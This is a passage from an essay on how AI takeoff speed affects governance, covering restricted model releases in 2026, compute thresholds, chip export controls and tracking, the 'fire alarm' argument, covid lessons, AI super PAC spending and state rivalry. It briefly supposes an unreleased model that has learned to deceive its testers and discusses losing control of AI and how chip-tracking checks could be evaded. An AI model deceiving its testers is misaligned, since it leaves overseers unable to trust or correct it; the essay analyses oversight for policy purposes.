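The two readings have different implications once companies stop releasing their best systems. If officials and voters pay attention because they can use AI, secrecy removes the warning even when progress is gradual. But if gradual progress is enough, restricting a release does little damage, because a system nearly as good will soon be on sale.

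Longer delays and faster progress both hide more from the public. For example, if some measure of AI ability doubled every four months, a model released to the public a month late would be about 16 per cent behind the best one in the laboratory. If it were released a year late, the laboratory's best model would score eight times as high, and a takeoff that looked gradual to the engineers could look sudden to everybody else.

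Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 the company gave it only to vetted partners who would use it for defence. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model that same week, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). By May the White House, after a year of dismantling Biden's safety measures, was planning to vet new models. The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it encourages developers to give the government early access but expressly rules out any compulsory licence.

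The government was less restrained in practice. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). On 30 September, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

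This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the ChatGPT explanation. Hardly any voters had used Mythos, yet it led an administration that disliked regulation to reverse its policy. Evidently, officials can be alarmed by a model they have only heard about.

But they heard about it because Anthropic told people, and it was a danger that a banker or a Treasury secretary already understood. Officials had also spent three years getting used to chatbots, so a claim that would have sounded absurd in 2021 was easy to believe. A company is much less likely to announce that its unreleased model has learned to deceive its testers, and a minister is much less likely to know what to do with the news. The American response concentrated on hacking and national security, so it doesn't show that governments will react the same way to evidence that people are losing control of AI.

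Gradualists can point out that the delays were short. OpenAI hoped to make GPT-5.6 widely available within weeks, and Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the public, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But Fable 5 has more safeguards, which block some of the abilities that frightened officials. Someone who uses it every day may learn almost nothing about why the government wanted to restrict the model, even while learning a lot about how useful it is.

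Restricted release also leaves most of the politics to a few companies and officials. Brad Carson, who runs a political fundraising group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government's handling of Fable was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Voters could contribute little. In Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 Americans two weeks after Mythos appeared, half were unfamiliar with the head of the company that made it, though this is only a rough sign of what they knew about the model.

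Even governments that built institutions to inspect AI laboratories may be refused access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let the British institute, renamed since Bletchley, test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. If companies can keep both the public and inspectors from seeing new models, gradual progress gives governments a useful warning only where the law requires someone to show them the models.

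## The case that computing power gave governments something to control

A law that makes companies show their strongest models to a government has to define which models it covers, and inspectors need a way to check that nobody is hiding one. In the early debates this seemed nearly impossible, because people pictured advanced AI as a program that a small group might write in a few rooms. By 2023 the strongest models were being trained in data centres that held tens of thousands of specialised chips. Officials can find such a data centre, count its chips and stop more from reaching it.

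People may have gone into AI policy because *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI, gave governments something physical to control. This explanation seems unrelated to takeoff speed, since governments could limit chips before a fast takeoff as well as during a gradual one.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

The standard account comes from 19 researchers at OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and other institutes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the other main ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They argue that compute is the easiest to govern because of four properties:

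1. Officials can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone cools it. Only about 140 data centres in the world could draw over 100 megawatts in 2023.
2. Its owners can withhold it. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and two people can't use the same processing time for different jobs.
3. Anyone can count it. Chips have known speeds, so the number of chips gives a fair estimate of what a developer could train.
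4. It comes from very few firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres.

Algorithms are much harder to control than computing power, because nobody can take one back after it is published. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skill is also hard to measure, and a free country can't stop skilled people from thinking or changing jobs.

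A determined developer could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, though Sastry and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this with an AI supercomputer. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since most large data centres run ordinary software. To find out, governments need the owners to report on their customers, which raises privacy problems.

Most regulation deals with finished products, but Sastry and colleagues argue for watching AI while a company is still training it. A finished model is far harder to track, because one copy runs on relatively few chips and thieves can steal the file. A dangerous model could also do damage inside the company before anyone sells it. The hardware is hardest to conceal during training. The measures they suggest include an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud companies about large customers,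 limits on how fast chips can exchange data with one another, and a requirement that several parties consent to a training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

### How the idea reached governments

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to describe chips as a way for governments to influence AI. He observed that machine learning depends on semiconductors from a complicated international supply chain, which states already treated as a matter of national security. Trade and industrial policy could therefore affect AI directly, even without laws about AI.

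Two months later OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, would have produced sevenfold growth. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) soon argued that developers could not afford this pace for long. Growth did turn out to be slower over a longer period. Sastry and colleagues give a doubling time of about six months since 2010, which is still fourfold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles only about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. This helps regulators, because a company can't buy thousands of chips without leaving records.

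The first major use of this kind of control had little to do with AI safety. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, in order to slow China's technological progress, especially its military progress. This was almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have been the cause. People from the governance field may have had some influence. CSET had studied AI chips, and Jason Matheny, its first director, had worked on technology and security in the Biden White House until that summer. But the US government would probably have wanted some version of the controls even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

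In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by the Harvard researcher Shavit (2023), proposed a three-part system that governments might use to enforce an agreement about AI through chips. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the *weights*, the numbers that make up the neural network in its memory. Developers keep enough records of each training run to prove that the run would have produced those snapshots. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a secret stock. The system exempts home computers and doesn't require developers to reveal their data or models.

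Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a developer with 30,000 chips secretly uses 3,000 of them for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine 50 chips at random. The chance that none of those 50 was used in the run is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 200. This assumes the developer can't tamper with the snapshots, and Shavit treated several such technical problems as unsolved.

Yudkowsky's TIME article came out in the same month and used compute to define what a moratorium would forbid. It is less clear that compute was why he wanted one, and the reasons Bourgon later gave for MIRI's change of strategy don't include it. MIRI's case suggests that compute influenced which policies people asked governments for more than their decision to ask.

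### What a large training run takes

Regulators count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the number in several American rules is 10<sup>26</sup>. Suppose each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice, partly because chips wait for data from one another. The run then needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

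which is about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips the run takes 97 days and, at the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, draws about 38 megawatts before cooling.

Renting the chips for the training run would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, not counting staff, failed attempts or data. A developer who doesn't want a cloud company to know about the run has to buy the chips instead, which would cost $750 million at an assumed $25,000 each.

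A small team has far too little money and computing power for such a run. MIRI's entire spending in 2020, about $7.4 million, would have paid for roughly five days of it. A group with a single server of eight such chips would need nearly a thousand years to finish it.

This weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 objection that a single careless team could make a law useless. If the first dangerous AI takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, the careless team has to be one of a few dozen organisations, whose locations are known and which use very large amounts of electricity. Getting all of them to comply is hard, but it is a much more ordinary political problem than getting every programmer on Earth to comply.

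### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used compute as a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a compute threshold as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that might be dangerous, so that regulators can demand tests, reports and incident monitoring.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What a developer above it has to do | Status in December 2026 |
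|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | In force |
| Biden's executive order | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the US government and share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force |

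Biden's order also covered computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, enough to finish the same run in about a month. The owner of the 30,000-chip cluster would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup>. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, and that 165 will have passed the European threshold. The forecast number rises faster each year, so a regulator with a fixed staff would have less and less time for each model. Governments could limit the number by raising the threshold as companies buy more chips, but improvements in software are a reason to lower it.

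### How better software weakens the control

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. If efficiency improves threefold every year, the compute that a fixed ability needs falls to a tenth after

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The table applies this to the run above. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the rent stays at $2 throughout.

| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | Chips for a 97-day run | Rent |
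|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 30,000 | $140 million |
| 2.1 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,000 | $14 million |
| 4.2 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 300 | $1.4 million |
| 6.3 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 30 | $140,000 |

Within about six years, the run goes from one only a giant company can do to one a small start-up could pay for with a credit card. Better chips would make it cheaper still. If inspectors can reliably find any cluster of 1,000 chips but nothing smaller, they can no longer track this particular ability after about three years.

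The same software also helps the biggest developers, who will by then have trained a much stronger AI on their 30,000 chips. If that AI can protect people from the weaker kind, governments can let old abilities spread and concentrate on the frontier, and a fixed threshold may be enough. If it can't, controlling chips only delays the danger, and the cap has to keep falling, as Yudkowsky proposed. The draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team faces the same erosion.

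How much governments could slow AI by controlling hardware also depends on takeoff speed. With Sastry and colleagues' six-month doubling time, hardware contributes two doublings a year to what developers can do. Threefold yearly software gains add another 1.6, for a total of 3.6, so a worldwide freeze on hardware would cut progress by more than half. If AI systems start doing AI research and software improves thirtyfold a year, as some forecasts of a software-driven intelligence explosion imply, software would contribute 4.9 of 6.9 doublings, and the same freeze would cut progress by less than a third. The compute needed for a given ability would also fall to a tenth in eight months instead of 25.

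Takeoff is slower and easier for governments to control when AI progress depends on hardware than when it comes mainly from software. Compute governance is therefore not fully separate from gradual takeoff as an explanation for the governance turn, since someone who expects AI to improve mainly through bigger data centres has reason both to expect a gradual takeoff and to think regulation can work. A researcher might have gone into policy because of either belief, and it would be hard even for the researcher to tell which.

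The calculation may be too pessimistic about a freeze, because software progress also depends on hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers need chips to test their ideas. With fewer chips, researchers would probably find improvements more slowly. If so, governments could make takeoff more gradual rather than wait to find out how fast it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped strategy might do this.

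### Whether training compute measures danger

The best-known attack on thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which adopts much of her criticism.

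*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways for a model to become more dangerous without crossing the compute threshold. A developer can adjust an existing model for a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Developers can also train a small model to copy a large one, a method called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less compute. SB 53 deals with part of this by counting the compute later used to adjust a model, but an extra 1 per cent will rarely take a model over the threshold.

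The more serious problem is *inference*, the compute that a finished model uses when it answers. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons at length before replying, can do much better than its training compute would suggest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold might match models above it this way, which threatens the whole approach. One of its charts shows a system that kept improving as its inference compute grew 10,000-fold. But each method eventually stops helping until researchers find a better one. A model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

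Regulators can't simply add inference to the total, because the same model would then be above the threshold for a customer who lets it think for a day and below it for one who wants a quick answer. The law would have to cover how a model is used as well as the model itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, lower threshold beside the 10<sup>26</sup> line might keep thresholds workable, but still predicts that inference will be a big challenge for them.

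In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler regard a compute threshold as one tool among many and think it is misguided to argue about whether compute or measured ability is the better test. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler also favour more research into *effective compute*, which adjusts the total for better algorithms.

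That is a good answer for a regulator who wants a list of models to examine, but it doesn't help much if the dangerous model is not on the list. Biden's order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one because narrow models can be dangerous with little compute. There may be other fields like biology that nobody has thought to write into a law.

Inference is a bigger problem for thresholds than for control of chips. Making a weak model strong by running it for much longer still takes hardware, and running a few hundred thousand copies takes a great deal of it. Cloud companies and chip designers estimated before 2024 that most AI compute was used for inference. If inference's share keeps growing, governments that can count and withhold chips will keep a good deal of influence over AI, even if the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold becomes much less useful.

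### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Governments can withhold chips only if the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which would have been about 10 per cent of the country's capacity for training AI. Higher estimates go up to 40 per cent. If the 140,000 chips were similar to those in the example and somebody could gather them, they would be enough for four runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at once.

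The lower estimate suggests that the controls handicap China fairly well. China would have far more chips if it could buy them freely, and smuggled chips cost more and arrive in smaller batches. But the same controls would be a poor way to enforce a moratorium, because a ban that lets through enough chips for four frontier runs a year would not prevent the catastrophe Yudkowsky had in mind.

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in other countries' data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's major customers, faced allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accepted in testimony to a congressional committee on 1 December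 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold to a customer it expected to divert them.

Huang's older objection to the controls is that they give his Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips. If he is right, each use of the controls weakens them, because they work only while a few firms in friendly countries make all the best chips. Sastry and colleagues cite Huawei's progress as a reason for concern, but note that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before October 2022. The advanced machines used to print chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Huang's objection is probably decisive over twenty years, but much weaker over the few years that many people now expect before human-level AI.

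### Export rules and chip tracking in late 2026

American policy has gone back and forth. In January 2025 Biden's officials announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May Trump's officials said they would not enforce it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register limits shipments to China to half the volume that the maker sells in the United States. The US government was also to take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the Business Times.

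By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China, but the approved total was six times the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Governments can use their control over chips to allow sales as well as block them, and AI safety doesn't seem to have been an important consideration either way in this case.

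Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and closed much of the rental loophole. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that rents more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If the data centre can't or won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew about these rentals. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

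The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The chips in the example would score 16,000 each if they worked with 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about 750 chips, which would take more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is far stricter than any of the training thresholds. It also applies to inference, because it limits access to chips however the customer uses them. Officials can still approve licence applications, however.

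Congress may go further. The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* describes four bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to the export rules, and the Remote Access Security Act would deal with rented chips. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are.

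A server can track a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is less than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him tracking is feasible, though never in writing. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied his account. By December Nvidia had announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of their chips.

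Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers can relay the signals through other computers or disable them. Relaying a signal can only add delay, so it can't make a distant chip seem close unless somebody also copies the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Disabling the signal would hide the chip's location, but an inspector would know from the missing replies which customer to visit. Hoefer's better point is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. An American or a Chinese company might be using a server in Singapore, so tracking would be useful mainly when combined with rules about customers.

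The bill might also be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among timed signals, inspections and other methods. The inspections need only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and officials took the full year, the first chip would be tracked more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall about 17-fold in that time.

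Supporters hope to attach the bills to the annual defence act. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

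All four bills concern where chips and chipmaking tools go and who may use them. An American company with 30,000 chips in Texas could still train whatever it liked on them. To check whether companies obeyed a limit on training, governments would need something like the snapshots Shavit proposed in 2023.

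## The case that more time does not help

Some people accept that takeoff will last years but still don't expect politics to make it much safer. Even a government that can count every chip in the world may not act on that information, or may act harmfully. The extra time helps only if governments notice the danger, get a rule into force, and choose a rule that reduces the danger, and different sceptics doubt different steps.

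### No agreed signal to act

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. About 75 per cent of students who were alone responded. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If three people each had an independent 75 per cent chance of responding, at least one would respond 98 per cent of the time.

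Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that embarrassment kept the students from reacting to the smoke. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student glances at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes the embarrassment of reacting because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

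He thought AI would only ever produce ambiguous warning signs, never a clear alarm. The first impressive things a machine does tend to be those that are easier than people had assumed. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about AGI. A sceptic can therefore explain away each new milestone, sometimes correctly. Since 2017 AI has passed several tests that people had proposed as the alarm, including holding a humanlike conversation and making art, but *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that there was still no wide agreement that AGI was near.

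Experts won't reliably raise the alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One concerned a test of language understanding. A few months later, researchers unexpectedly improved results on that test, though not to the level the panellist had ruled out.

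This argument is an objection to the claim that governments will notice the danger. It is weaker against governments than against the researchers Yudkowsky was addressing, because a law needs only a majority, not general agreement. Governments acted in 2023, and again after Mythos, while experts were still arguing about how close AGI was.

People can also choose an alarm in advance. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. The reader suggested picking a fairly arbitrary advance in AI and training people to react to it. Compute thresholds already work a little like this, but none of those in American or European law requires a developer to stop.

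The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that governments were twice as likely to notice the danger in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one. If Yudkowsky is right that they are no more likely to notice it in a gradual takeoff, the chance that policy work succeeds there falls from 12.6 to 6.3 per cent, which is still 14 times the figure for a fast takeoff. His essay argued against waiting for a clear sign before starting to prepare, so it supports early policy work at least as well as it supports pessimism.

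### What governments did with the warning of a pandemic

A government can notice a danger and still fail to act on the warning. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used covid to examine three advantages people expect from a gradual takeoff: learning from weaker versions of the problem, seeing warning signs, and having time to agree that the problem is serious.

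The SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown what a new coronavirus could do, but many countries failed to draw general lessons from it before covid. In February 2020 governments could see the covid epidemic coming, yet many let a month pass without buying protective equipment or building up testing. As late as March, some writers still called the virus no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions become more competent before general AI arrives, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

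One reader thought covid looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had suddenly gone from irrelevant to important. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while readiness before 2020 was a better guide to one lasting years. The second comparison supports her case, because governments had about 17 years after SARS to prepare.

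Another reader pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act on covid, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast the problem grows. If infections double every four days, they grow about 33,000-fold in two months. If some measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it grows by 41 per cent in the same time. A response that was far too slow for covid could be quick enough for an AI takeoff lasting several years. But the same reader doubted that AI would ever produce the sense of crisis that made governments act within two months.

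Some governments moved very fast once they were in a crisis. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. The fastest any new vaccine had been developed before was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. The US government's Operation Warp Speed paid companies to start manufacturing vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency.

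Warp Speed paid companies to do something they already wanted to do. Its AI equivalent would be a crash programme of safety research, which a frightened government could probably start within months. Stopping companies from training profitable models is more like a lockdown. Governments closed large parts of their economies in the spring of 2020, so they can impose enormous costs on business at short notice, but they did it when hospitals were filling up. Even Warp Speed, the best example of a fast response, relied partly on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

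Krakovna's comparison is mostly an argument against the claim that governments will act in time. It may be too favorable to them in one respect. A few countries, such as New Zealand, handled the first year of covid well by closing their borders, but closed borders can't protect a careful country from a superintelligence built by a careless one.

### Years of profit

AI developers make money from AI even as the danger grows, whereas hardly anyone made money from the spread of covid itself. A longer takeoff gives developers more years to earn money, acquire customers who depend on their products, and spend some of the profits on politics. One reader of Krakovna's post expected dangerous AI to find human allies very easily, and thought those allies would help prevent an effective response.

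American elections offer the best evidence so far. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began work in August 2025 with money from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules to override state laws. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the network was modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

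A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to argue for stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026), although Sledge says Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. People who profit from AI were therefore paying for both sides. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office says both main networks accept some guardrails, so "pro" and "anti" regulation are misleading labels. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says a key dispute is over states' power to make their own rules.

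Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending on 68 congressional seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two networks that add up to about $117 million. This figure is higher probably because it includes other kinds of spending and state races. The table lists some of the main contests.

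| Contest | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future, about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, US Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham from committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Montana, US House | $590,428 for the Republican Aaron Flint from Leading the Future's Republican arm | Flint lost |
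| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for the Republican Byron Donalds from Leading the Future | Donalds won, but came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee from Public First | Foushee won, and kept her seat in November |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and his defeat was the industry's best-known success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that he promised on election night not to take his cues from either company.

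The win counts are less informative than they look, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. But according to UA.News, Leading the Future thought money had more effect in primaries, where few voters know the candidates, which could also explain the low spending on general elections.

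Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe the South Carolina result as remarkable in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Annie Andrews had nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the Straits Times' *US midterms* notes other advantages they had: the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. One election can't show how many votes AI money gained or lost.

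The industry also doesn't need to win many elections to block a federal bill. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. As an invented example, suppose a safety bill has an 80 per cent chance at each of the House, the Senate and the White House, and so a 51 per cent chance of becoming law. If lobbying lowers the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, the bill's chance of becoming law falls to 22 per cent, even though it is still more likely than not to pass any one stage.

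This is a strong argument against expecting governments to act quickly, but a longer takeoff also gives the industry time to make enemies. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's political giving that he dropped a planned $25 million donation. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept criticising AI money after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and won his state senate race. Legislators who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

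Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and plans to spend again in 2028. It can probably delay strict laws for years, and in a short takeoff they may then come too late. Its opponents also have different priorities. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may not care about losing control of AI, and the resulting law may do little to prevent it.

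### Rivalry between states

Before the Texas primary in March 2026, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination.

The same appeal could push a government that takes AI very seriously into a race, as Sputnik did. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht gives older examples in which fear of a rival's growing strength helped cause a war, including Japan's war with Russia in 1904 and Germany's decisions in 1914. He thinks some countries might attack before a rival gets better AI, or before a target can use AI to defend itself.

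In this case, governments notice the danger and act, but badly. The earlier calculation assumed that a bad response does no harm, which may be too optimistic. Suppose a government that notices the danger has a 30 per cent chance of doing something useful and a 40 per cent chance of joining a race that does as much harm as the useful action would do good. Warning that government makes things worse on average, and a takeoff that gives it more time to respond makes things worse still.

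Gradual progress does reduce one motive for racing. If AI ability doubles every month, a country six months ahead has AI 64 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every year, the same lead makes its AI only 41 per cent more capable, and a country that pauses to test its systems is unlikely to lose everything. But a gradual takeoff also contains more years in which a frightened government might start a war.

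States have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous weapons. Leicht cites the limits on nuclear and biological weapons as successes, though the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Large training runs are, for now, harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. Katja Grace's selfish reason to slow down also applies, but only to governments that believe the winner of the race would probably die too. Learning that AI is powerful, but not that it might escape control, encourages officials to race.

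### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is plenty of time and that emergency politics is itself a danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They separate inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, and say each step has its own delays. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned whole factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be at least as slow to hand important decisions to AI, partly because the law already restricts what they can do.

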